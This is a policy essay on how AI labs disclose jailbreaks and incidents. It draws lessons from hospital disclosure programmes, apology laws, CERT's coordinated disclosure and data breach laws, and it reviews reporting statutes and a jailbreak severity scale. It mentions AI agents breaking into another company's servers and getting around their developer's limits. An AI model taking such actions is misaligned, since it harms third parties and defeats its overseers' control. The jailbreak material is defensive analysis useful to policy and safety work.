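A company that doesn't yet know what caused a failure could still benefit from explaining how the failure came to light. Early statements about the failure itself are often wrong, as OpenAI's first email to the Australian government was. But the explanation has to reflect well on the company. A company gains little by saying it came forward because a newspaper had called.

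Experiments have produced conflicting results about which companies benefit from revealing bad news themselves. In *Softening the blow* (2013), self-disclosure did not help companies with a good reputation but considerably helped others. Beldad, Laar and Hegner (2018) presented 273 Dutch participants with fictional crises and found that self-disclosure increased both trust in companies with a good reputation and willingness to buy from them. The scenarios differed, and neither result is strong enough to outweigh the other.

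This matters for AI companies because many people already distrust them. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Polls like this measure general attitudes, and even one taken just after an AI incident could not show whether the company helped itself by admitting it, because there would be no comparison group that had heard the same news from someone else.

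A confession can also look calculated. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that stealing thunder worked when people were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. The tactic may therefore work less well for AI companies, since critics such as Klonick already read OpenAI's account of the break-in as partly advertising. In *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, Zhou and Shin compared six pairs of real crises and concluded that the tactic may not be equally effective in Western and non-Western settings.

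The experiments measure what people think after reading a short text. A regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer has more time to think and more reason to investigate, so evidence from hospitals is more useful for understanding what happens after an admission.

### The Michigan hospitals

Before 2001 the University of Michigan Health System passed malpractice claims to defence lawyers, as was usual. In July 2001 it began to investigate each claim itself. When it found an error, it admitted fault and offered compensation; otherwise it explained why it had found no error and fought the claim. By February 2003 it was also looking for injuries that nobody had complained about and using what it learned to make care safer.

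*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared 1,131 claims made between 1995 and 2007.

| | Before the programme | After full adoption | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient visits and stays, monthly | 7.03 | 4.52 | −36% |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient visits and stays, monthly | 2.13 | 0.75 | −65% |
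| Median time to settle a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years | −30% |
| Liability costs per $1,000 of revenue, monthly average | $18.91 | $7.78 | −59% |

The fall in claims could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 56%, while the fall in lawsuits is more certain. Claims had been steady before 2001, so the programme did not begin during a decline, as the steamboat laws did. But malpractice claims fell across Michigan in the later years of the study, and without a comparison group, the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from disclosure. The health system also employed its own doctors and owned its insurer, which made it much easier to offer money quickly. It usually settled in its own name, so individual doctors were rarely listed in the national database of malpractice payments.

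Later work in Massachusetts added a comparison group. *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) compared four hospitals that adopted similar programmes with others that had not. New claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, most other outcomes did not change, and none got worse. *Reassessing the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims* (LeCraw, Montanera and Mroz, 2023) alleged three serious flaws in the statistics. The original researchers' reply, *A Rejoinder on the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals’ Malpractice*, defended their method but said they had not intended a causal analysis. The safest conclusion is that these hospitals could be open without paying more, which does not show that openness saved them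 money.

Most disclosures did not lead to a payment. In *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism About Communication-And-Resolution*, Mello, Kachalia and colleagues (2017) found that 91% of the events in two hospital systems did not qualify for compensation and only 5% led to a claim or lawsuit. The median payment was $75,000.

The programmes have had good results but are not routine. Benjamin and Gallagher (2026), in *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency*, report that support for the idea is high but few organisations put it into practice reliably. Medicare, the largest American buyer of health care, now requires hospitals to state whether they have such a programme. Britain and the Australian state of Victoria have gone further and made candour a legal duty, though Benjamin and Gallagher worry that this can lead hospitals to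 treat it as a formality.

### Laws that protect apologies

Thirty-nine American states and the District of Columbia passed laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court. Legislators expected doctors to apologise more and patients to sue less.

McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi studied apology laws in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019), using eight years of a large insurer's records covering about 90% of American doctors in one specialty. The laws made no difference for doctors who performed surgery. For those who did not, the number of claims stayed the same but each claim was 46% more likely to become a lawsuit, according to a university summary on Newswise. Their average payouts more than doubled. McMichael's follow-up, *Insuring Apologies* (2020), found that the laws raised doctors' insurance premiums by 10% to 16%.

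Ho and Liu, by contrast, found that payments were 13% lower in states with apology laws, according to the research review *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*. The national database they used covers every specialty but contains only cases in which somebody paid, so it cannot show whether more patients sued and lost.

The Michigan result and McMichael's can both be right, because admitting errors can raise or lower the number of lawsuits. Patients learn about errors they might never have noticed, but the admission may also make them less angry. The number of lawsuits is the number of errors, times the share of patients who know about them, times the share of those who sue.

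In an example with invented numbers, doctors make 100 errors that patients can't easily see. If the doctors say nothing, 20 patients find out anyway and half of them sue, resulting in 10 lawsuits. If the doctors apologise but offer nothing, all 100 patients know, and even if only 15% sue, there are 15 lawsuits. If the hospital also explains what happened and offers fair compensation, perhaps 5% sue, resulting in 5 lawsuits. Because disclosure informs five times as many patients, it reduces lawsuits only if the share of informed patients who sue falls by more than four-fifths, from 50% to below 10%.

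This fits the difference between surgeons and other doctors. Patients with a sponge left inside them know that something went wrong, so they learn little from an apology, but a patient whose doctor overlooked a symptom may blame bad luck until the doctor apologizes.

The laws also gave little protection. Most covered expressions of sympathy but not explanations of what went wrong, which are what patients value. Pilots who report to NASA, by contrast, can avoid the penalty itself. McMichael and colleagues measured the effect of the laws, so their results provide little evidence about the effect of a well-prepared apology from a hospital that intends to pay.

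The distinction between visible and hidden failures is probably the most useful part of this research for AI companies. The victim had already announced the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI had little left to hide, but Australian officials learned of the Medicare incident only because OpenAI told them. The Michigan programme probably kept patients out of court mainly by compensating them, and companies can't copy that in the many AI incidents where there is no injured person to compensate.

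### The Morris worm and CERT

People in computer security have long argued about disclosure, and much of the field's system for handling it began with one incident. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program, or worm, onto the early internet. It destroyed no files, but it copied itself so many times that infected machines became unusable. The usual estimate, which was always a rough guess, is that it infected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the network. Many administrators disconnected their machines to protect them, which also cut them off from the emails containing the fix.

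Within weeks the Defense Department's research agency had paid for a Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, now the CERT Coordination Center. The team took reports of problems and passed on warnings. The agency could move fast because, like the central bankers after Herstatt failed, it needed nothing from a legislature. By the four tests, CERT has had staff and a budget for decades and has clearly survived, but it cannot compel anyone and depends on government contracts.

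At first CERT kept reported flaws secret until the maker had fixed them, with no deadline. Some makers took their time. Frustrated researchers began publishing flaws in full, on mailing lists that anyone could read, including attackers. Coordinated disclosure grew up as a compromise between the two. A typical case goes like this:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maker. If the maker doesn't answer, or several makers share the flaw, the finder can ask a coordinator such as CERT to contact them.
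2. The maker reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is.
3. The two sides agree on a publication date. CERT's normal limit, adopted in 2000, is 45 days, and Google's security researchers generally allow 90.
4. The maker writes and tests a fix, known as a patch.
5. The maker releases the patch, and one or both sides publish a description of the flaw so that users know to install it.
6. If the deadline passes without a patch, the finder or coordinator can publish anyway. They may also publish early if attackers are already using the flaw.

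The threat in the last step gives the maker a reason to hurry. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models a public body that chooses how long the maker has before publication. The maker bears only part of the damage that attacks do to its customers, so without a deadline it tends to patch later than would be best for everyone. A shorter deadline corrects for this, but one that is too short exposes users before they have a patch.

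### Whether publication speeds repairs or attacks

Publicizing a software flaw seems to bring both faster patches and more attacks. In *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004) found that makers responded quickly when flaws were disclosed immediately, but that attacks also became more frequent, at least for a while. In a larger analysis published in 2010, Arora and three colleagues estimated that a maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day once the flaw was public.

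These estimates are reliable only if they compare similar flaws. People who find flaws may report the most dangerous ones privately, and makers fix those first, so secrecy can appear to speed up repairs in a raw comparison.

In 2012, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş of the security company Symantec searched records from 11 million computers for attacks on flaws that nobody had yet disclosed. They found 18 such flaws, which attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. Secrecy had not protected the early victims, who were few and probably chosen with care, but disclosure drew many new attackers. Releasing a patch doesn't end the danger at once, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw and then attack users who haven't installed it.

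### Telling the people affected

Data breach laws require companies to tell people when somebody has stolen their personal information. By the end of 2009, 45 American states had one. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, compared identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission before and after each state acted. They used 800 observations, one per state for each half-year from 2002 to 2009, and controlled for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes. They could not count breaches instead, because reported breaches rise once a law requires reporting.

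Romanosky and colleagues found that data breach notification laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by about 6%. The estimate is fragile. iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* reported that the 2008 version of the same study had found no significant effect. Victims also report these crimes themselves and often don't know who took their data; in one survey that Romanosky and colleagues cite, 56% didn't know.

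*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) still describes the question as "far from settled". Every state had such a law by then. Kesari objects in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* that scholars treat these laws as alike, although they differ in who must be told of a breach, how much risk triggers a notice and who can sue. An average effect across all the laws could hide some that work well.

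Romanosky and colleagues also quote an objection from the law professor Fred Cate, that a notification letter is wasted if the breach is harmless and otherwise only leaves people to protect themselves. This is too harsh on letters about harmful breaches, since someone who has been warned can freeze their credit or close an account. But the objection suggests a useful test for AI incident notices, whether the recipient can act on them. Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials. An ordinary user can do nothing about a chatbot jailbreak, though another AI company might be able to.

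### Share prices and the temptation to hide

*Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared cyberattacks that American public companies disclosed with attacks that companies knew about but kept quiet until outsiders found out. Share values fell by about 0.7% after disclosed attacks and by about 3.6% in the month when a hidden attack was revealed. The fall was 4.8% when the company had kept quiet for at least two weeks.

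Amir and colleagues conclude that managers disclose the milder attacks and hide the worse ones, so part of the gap reflects the damage done by the attack itself rather than the effect of hiding it. The data also exclude hidden attacks that nobody discovered.

Even if the whole gap were a punishment for hiding, it would not always deter a manager who cared only about the share price. Disclosing an attack costs 0.7% for certain, while hiding it costs 3.6% only if someone finds out, so hiding costs less on average when the chance of discovery is below about 19% (0.7 ÷ 3.6). If severity explains most of the gap, the temptation to hide is greater. For an attack that would cost 3% if disclosed and 3.6% if exposed, hiding costs less on average when the chance of exposure is below about 83%.

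These sums leave out fines, lawsuits and lost licences, which Cruise's experience in California suggests can matter far more than a month of stock market losses. Even so, AI companies have the least reason to volunteer the incidents that outsiders are least able to discover. If an agent breaks into another company's servers, the victim may notice, but if it breaks its limits inside its own developer's network, only the developer's employees and logs can provide evidence of it.

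### How jailbreaks differ from software flaws

AI companies have borrowed much of their practice on jailbreaks from software security, including private reports and rewards for finders. The fit is imperfect.

| | Software flaw | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Usually a change to specific code | New training or filters that make the jailbreak work less often |
| Side effects of the repair | Usually small | May block harmless requests |
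| Products affected | One, unless others share the code | Possibly several companies' models |
| Skill needed once it is public | Often considerable | Often only copying some text |
| Delivering the repair | Users must install it | Immediate for a model on the company's own servers, impossible to enforce for downloaded copies |

The case for a fixed deadline is weaker when a flaw has no clean repair. A software maker can usually show that a patch closes a flaw, whereas an AI company can show that a new filter stops the reported prompt almost every time, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June, but a reworded version may still get through. Pressure to act quickly may also lead a company to use a crude filter that makes the model worse for other users. Arora's finding that publication speeds up patches may therefore not apply to good repairs of AI models.

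Publishing a jailbreak in full is more dangerous than publishing a software flaw because a jailbreak is easier to copy. The difference is one of degree, since some software flaws are also easy to use once somebody has packaged the attack. But the description of a jailbreak can be the attack itself, so there may be no period when only experts can use it. Publishing the prompt helps an attacker much more than announcing that the jailbreak exists, which models it affects and how serious it is.

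Much of the harm after a software patch falls on people who are slow to install it. A company can avoid this with models that run on its own servers, because it can update them for every user at once. That makes it safer to publish details of a weakness after repairing it, if the repair works and no other company's model has the same weakness. For models that people have already downloaded, the developer can release a safer version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

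A jailbreak that works on several models also creates a problem that CERT would recognise, since telling one company leaves the others exposed and telling all of them means sharing a dangerous technique with competitors. In March 2025, Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to share information about jailbreaks and other weaknesses through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security. It reports "concrete safety and security improvements" in the first year but gives no figures or examples, so outsiders can't judge how well the arrangement works.

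The Frontier Model Forum also argues that sharing a finding should not automatically trigger a duty to report it to a regulator, because companies would then share less. That is plausible, given how few reports pilots sent when the FAA collected them. But this arrangement is also convenient for the companies and leaves the government dependent on what they choose to pass on. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments. A month later, Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak in a model made by Anthropic, a fellow Forum member.

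## How AI labs should disclose jailbreaks and early incidents

Laws that require AI companies to report incidents mostly cover disasters, so a lab that learns of a serious jailbreak usually has to decide for itself whom to tell, how soon and in how much detail. Researchers and policy groups give conflicting advice, some of it better supported by experience in older industries.

### What companies must report now

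California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Under the text published by Counsel Stack, developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law covers four kinds of event:

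- Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

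LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a risk counts as catastrophic only above a threshold of fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. A jailbreak alone fits none of the four categories of incident that developers must report. Even if a criminal used a jailbroken model to help kill one person, the developer would probably have nothing to report, because nobody stole the weights and the model was still doing what its user asked.

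Most of the break-ins of 2026 also fall outside the definition. OpenAI's agents injured nobody at Hugging Face and caused far less than a billion dollars in damage. The fourth category might apply, since the agents got around OpenAI's limits during a test of something other than deception. But lawyers could argue either side, because getting around limits doesn't necessarily mean deceiving the company that set them.

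New York and Illinois have similar laws with shorter deadlines. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. According to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, a report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved a model in internal use. A company could comply without explaining the cause.

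Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier AI models. The audits start in 2028. According to the Illinois Senate Democrats, developers must report incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that Illinois and two other states have in effect set a national standard, since developers operate nationwide.

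The EU AI Act is broader in one way, because its definition of a serious incident includes any event in which an AI system leads, even indirectly, to someone's death. One killing after a jailbreak could therefore count. The definition also covers serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. Stolen credentials may not amount to any of these. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act, which OpenAI signed, adds serious cybersecurity breaches, a category that fits the Hugging Face break-in much better.

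American securities rules require listed companies to disclose cybersecurity incidents that would matter to investors. But the rules cover only incidents that endanger the company's own systems or data, so a company whose model hacks someone else may not have to disclose it.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency | January 2026 |
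| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | A state office | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
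| US securities rules | Material cybersecurity incident | 4 business days after the company judges it material | Investors, through a public filing | December 2023 |

The penalties under New York's RAISE Act are small. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the state cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law's main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the maximum fine for a first violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

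The public will learn little from California's reports. CalMatters (2025) explains that they are exempt from public records requests and that even the copies for legislators may leave out what companies call trade secrets. The office's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

High thresholds help because an office that received tens of thousands of reports a year might miss the important ones. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a study of reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries, treats compulsory thresholds and voluntary channels as separate tools that a government can combine. American aviation combines them by requiring reports of accidents and letting people report lesser hazards voluntarily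 to NASA. The state AI laws require reports above the threshold but give companies little reason to report anything below it.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Jailbreaks will keep appearing however good the safeguards become. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, published in June 2026, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. The proof doesn't show how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find or how much damage they could do. Companies and officials need some way to tell the serious ones from the rest.

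Anthropic published a draft scale in July, after the dispute over Fable 5. It had worked on the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and modelled it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The draft covers only help with cyberattacks. Scorers award points on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score goes to output that matches an expert's or greatly speeds up an expert's work.
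- **Breadth** is how many kinds of target or task the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single flaw scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, and one that a trusted reporter keeps secret gets zero.

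The total score gives a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad it is. Scorers can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it because no fix is expected, for example, or because the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another.

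*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes some of Anthropic's own examples of how it rates jailbreaks. A public prompt that switches off safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4. In another example, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used software. This would have been serious before the flaw became public in December 2021, but it would be rated CJS-0 today because ordinary scanners detect the flaw.

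The Frontier Model Forum has since taken up the idea, proposing a CVSS-style system based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, 10 November 2026). Wider backing makes companies more likely to use the same terms for the same thing, but the Forum is still a body of AI companies.

Resilient Cyber points out that the four axes don't measure where a jailbreak occurs, though the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. It also reports that the American government has stopped basing its software repair deadlines on CVSS scores, which don't reflect whether anyone is attacking a flaw. It would prefer that an independent body own the scale, and suggests OWASP, a software security group. Its author helped found OWASP's scoring project,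 so he has a stake in that choice, but the worry about companies grading themselves is reasonable.

### Two findings, each scored twice

Two invented findings show how far apart honest scorers could end up. The first is narrow: it gets a model to find one common type of flaw in small programs. The second is universal: it gets a model to help with most stages of a cyberattack, and a competitor found it within days of the model's release. For simplicity, suppose that every axis runs from 0 to 4, and that totals of 1–4, 5–8, 9–12 and 13–16 give levels 1 to 4. (These bands are an assumption for the example, not Anthropic's.)

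| | Narrow, scored by the company | Narrow, scored by an outsider | Universal, scored by the company | Universal, scored by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Breadth | Not scored | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Discoverability | Not scored | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 0 | 6 | 8 | 13 |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-2 | CJS-2 | CJS-4 |

The scorers differ by two levels on each finding, though they never differ by more than two points on any axis. If each level is five times as serious as the last, a two-level gap is a 25-fold difference in seriousness. An official who receives two reports marked CJS-2 could have the outsider's score for the minor finding and the company's score for the grave one.

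The disagreement over the narrow finding is about whether the capability gain is 0 or 1. The company says weaker models can find the same flaws. The outsider replies that the company tried only easy programs and that a stronger model might do better on hard ones. Amazon's finding in June led to a similar disagreement. More testing could settle it, but the company usually decides which tests to run.

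Discoverability causes a different problem because disclosure changes the score. The company gives the universal finding a zero on this axis because the competitor has kept it secret. If somebody posts the technique online, the company's total for the finding rises from 8 to 12, and the finding moves from CJS-2 to CJS-3. The total makes sense as a measure of present danger, but a lab that uses it to decide whether to warn anyone could delay the warning because the technique is still secret. It would be better to choose the response from the first three axes and use discoverability to decide how fast to act.

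Labs have a reason to give jailbreaks of their own models low severity scores. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) observes that developers like to boast about models that withstood outside testing, so admitting to a universal jailbreak hurts them. The competitor that reported the jailbreak has a reason to score it high. A company that wants customers to think its model is formidable might even exaggerate the severity of its own incident, as Klonick suspected after the Hugging Face break-in.

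Anthropic's rule that nobody can lower the calculated level protects against managers overruling a high score, but not against someone scoring the axes too low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. To overrule the expert, a lab would need its leaders' approval and would have to count the case in its published statistics. Publishing the four axis scores would also help, since readers could see which judgement produced the level.

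### Where outsiders can send a jailbreak

Many people who find jailbreaks don't work for a lab, and they often have nowhere safe to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to do so. For jailbreaks that give help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, both companies require researchers to apply to a programme and sign a confidentiality agreement, which can bind them even after the company has fixed the problem. It is unclear whether a researcher who has signed one may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

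In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, evidence that a universal jailbreak had produced detailed guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google relies on feedback buttons in its products, saying that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several fields. A complete fix may require that work, but a company can acknowledge a report and block the reported technique in the meantime.

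Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a finding without a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to government pressure in June, not to a difference in danger. The only other plausible reason seems to be that a weapons technique may be riskier to discuss even after the flaw is fixed.

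*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes three changes: a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that legally protect researchers acting in good faith, and a centre that passes reports of each flaw to every company it affects. Researchers need legal protection because looking for jailbreaks usually breaks a company's terms of use, so even those acting in good faith risk losing their accounts or being sued. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation.

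Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that the centre notify the affected labs and the government at the same time, give the labs a limited time to fix the flaw, and then let the finder publish. The centre would also report how long each company takes to fix flaws. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends AI flaw reports to CERT, the body set up after the Morris worm. Gleave's organisation tests models for several developers and might get work from such a centre, but the gaps the article describes are easy to verify.

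A central store of working jailbreaks would be a valuable target for thieves. CERT has held details of unpublished software flaws for decades, which suggests the risk is manageable, though a stolen jailbreak may take less skill to use than a software flaw.

### Telling the public

The best argument for disclosing incidents promptly is that companies fix problems faster when the problems are public, as Arora and colleagues found with software patches. Disclosure also reaches people the company would not have thought to tell, and it lets outsiders check the company's account. In 2026 Google spoke about its model's break-ins only after a newspaper asked.

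A lab can get these benefits without publishing the prompt. Even an announcement without details may prompt attackers to search for the jailbreak, so the case for announcing immediately is weaker when a fix is only days away.

Publicity can also help people who want stricter AI laws. If Kingdon is right, a group with a finished bill should publicise any incident that fits it before attention fades, which is also the usual advice to advocates. Senator Kefauver's staff did this in 1962 when they leaked the story of Frances Kelsey and thalidomide. People who stay silent after a vivid incident leave others, including the company at fault, to explain what went wrong.

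The objection to disclosure is that it rewards people for raising alarm. An advocate who needs headlines has little reason to wait for a careful severity score, and Love Canal shows that public fear can persist after the evidence for it weakens. The most open companies also give advocates the most material. If every near miss they admit leads to a campaign against them, they will probably admit fewer.

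Advocates can avoid some of this by keeping to confirmed facts and criticising concealment more harshly than failure. They should also check that their bill would have helped prevent the incident that prompted it, unlike the 1,500-hour rule that followed the Colgan crash.

### Telling the government first

Confidential reporting to the government limits how many people learn a dangerous technique. Officials may know things the lab does not, such as whether a hostile group is already trying something similar, and they can test the jailbreak on other companies' models. The case for confidential reporting is strong when a jailbreak gives real help with biological weapons, because a mistaken publication could never be undone.

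How well disclosure works depends heavily on which officials receive the report. Pilots trusted NASA with reports they would not send to the FAA, and AI companies may be just as wary of CAISI after the Fable 5 order. Wei and Heim compare reporting systems run by regulators with those run by agencies without regulatory powers. Staff also have to read the reports promptly, which did not happen in Australia. A better recipient would be a permanently staffed office that can't punish the sender but can alert the agencies that act on threats.

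If only officials see the reports, the public can't tell whether companies fix flaws promptly or whether officials act on the reports. Regularly publishing statistics would reduce this problem without revealing any jailbreak technique.

CNAS and others propose matching the response to the severity of the jailbreak. Minor jailbreaks would go into a yearly count, and serious ones would trigger calls to officials and rival labs within a day. This saves effort and keeps officials from treating a trivial bypass as an emergency. It works badly in the first hours, when the lab knows least about severity but must still choose a tier. Labs should start with the highest tier that a competent scorer could defend and mark it as provisional, because a lab would hesitate to choose a high tier early if it expected the choice to be permanent.

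### Immunity or liability

Supporters of safe harbour want to reduce penalties for companies that report failures promptly and honestly. The pilots' waiver is their best precedent, and the White House's November advice on limiting regulatory liability has the same aim. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers may avoid documenting risks because the records could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. The same concern might also explain why developers don't answer some jailbreak reports.

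In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that AI companies take too many risks because other people would bear most of the harm. He would make companies liable for certain harms even if nobody could prove carelessness. Because a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, he would also let courts award punitive damages for smaller incidents that could easily have been catastrophes.

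Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose no more than $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $50 million. It can ignore the other $950 million. If the system also has a 1 in 10 chance of a small incident that reveals the danger, making the company pay an extra $9.5 billion in damages after such an incident would make up the difference, since a tenth of $9.5 billion is $950 million.

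In this example, a small incident costs the company $9.5 billion if anyone finds out, so the company has a very strong reason to hide it. If outsiders would discover half of all hidden incidents, the penalty for hiding one would have to add at least another $9.5 billion to make disclosure cheaper. Weil's proposal therefore needs strong whistleblower protection and outside access to company logs.

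But his version of liability would remove one reason for secrecy. If a plaintiff doesn't have to prove negligence, a record of what the engineers knew is less damaging in court. The scholars' warning applies mainly to current law, under which such records can decide a case.

A safe harbour can be combined with liability because the two can apply to different payments. A regulator could waive its fine for a company that reports within the deadline, while victims could still sue for their losses. The safe harbour should not cover concealment or repeated recklessness, just as NASA's programme does not protect pilots who commit crimes. For a jailbreak that has hurt nobody, liability provides no direct guidance, and the waiver matters more.

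### A jailbreak reported by a competitor

Suppose a competitor's testers find that a jailbreak in a lab's newest public model unlocks help with most stages of a cyberattack, and the competitor tells the lab. There is no sign yet that anyone else knows. The table shows what each position on disclosure implies in this case.

| Position | Users | Government | Rival labs | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
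| Prompt publicity | A warning within days | Told with everyone else, or just before | Told with everyone else | Existence and severity within days, the technique later if at all |
| Government first | Told when officials agree | Full details on the first day | Told by officials or with their agreement | A summary when officials agree |
| Tiers by severity | A warning if they can act on it | Told within a day at high levels | Told within a day at high levels | A notice after repair, or at a deadline |
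| Safe harbour | No special rule | A full, frank report in return for a waiver | Lessons passed on by the recipient | Lessons without names |
| Stronger liability | Whatever reduces likely harm | Whatever reduces likely harm | Whatever reduces likely harm | Facts may emerge in court |
| Protected channels | Told when the waiting period ends | Told by the centre, along with affected labs | Told by the centre | The finder publishes after the waiting period |

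**On day 1**, the lab acknowledges the email, reproduces the jailbreak, preserves its logs and puts one senior person in charge. At OpenAI, the early signs of the Hugging Face break-in did not get from one team to another. The lab gives the jailbreak a provisional score at the high end and asks the competitor to score it separately. No current law clearly requires a report, because no harm has occurred.

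That evening the two companies send officials a joint written note. It describes what the jailbreak unlocks, what they have and haven't tested, and where they disagree. Anthropic complained in June that officials had given it only verbal evidence. Telling officials a day or two before the public does little harm if the lab keeps to a public deadline, though supporters of prompt publicity would object. If the lab hasn't replied by the next day, the competitor should go to the government alone.

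On day 2, the lab warns its rivals, unlike United Airlines, which in 1974 sent its warning about the Dulles approach only to its own pilots. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks among the weaknesses member companies have agreed to share. The first message only needs to describe the jailbreak's effect and offer the technique to named security staff who confirm they will test for it.

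Between days 3 and 7, the lab puts a temporary filter in place and searches its logs for earlier use of the technique. How fast it should take the remaining steps depends on what it finds. If someone has used the jailbreak to attack a hospital, for example, the lab should tell the hospital and the authorities at once, and warn the public without waiting for a full repair. Similarly, CERT may publish early when attackers are already using a flaw. Reporting laws may also apply at this point, depending on the harm.

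If the logs show no misuse, ordinary users don't need a warning yet, because they can't act on it. The lab should immediately tell businesses that have given the model access to their own systems, because they can restrict that access. It should also tell anyone whose harmless requests the filter is likely to block.

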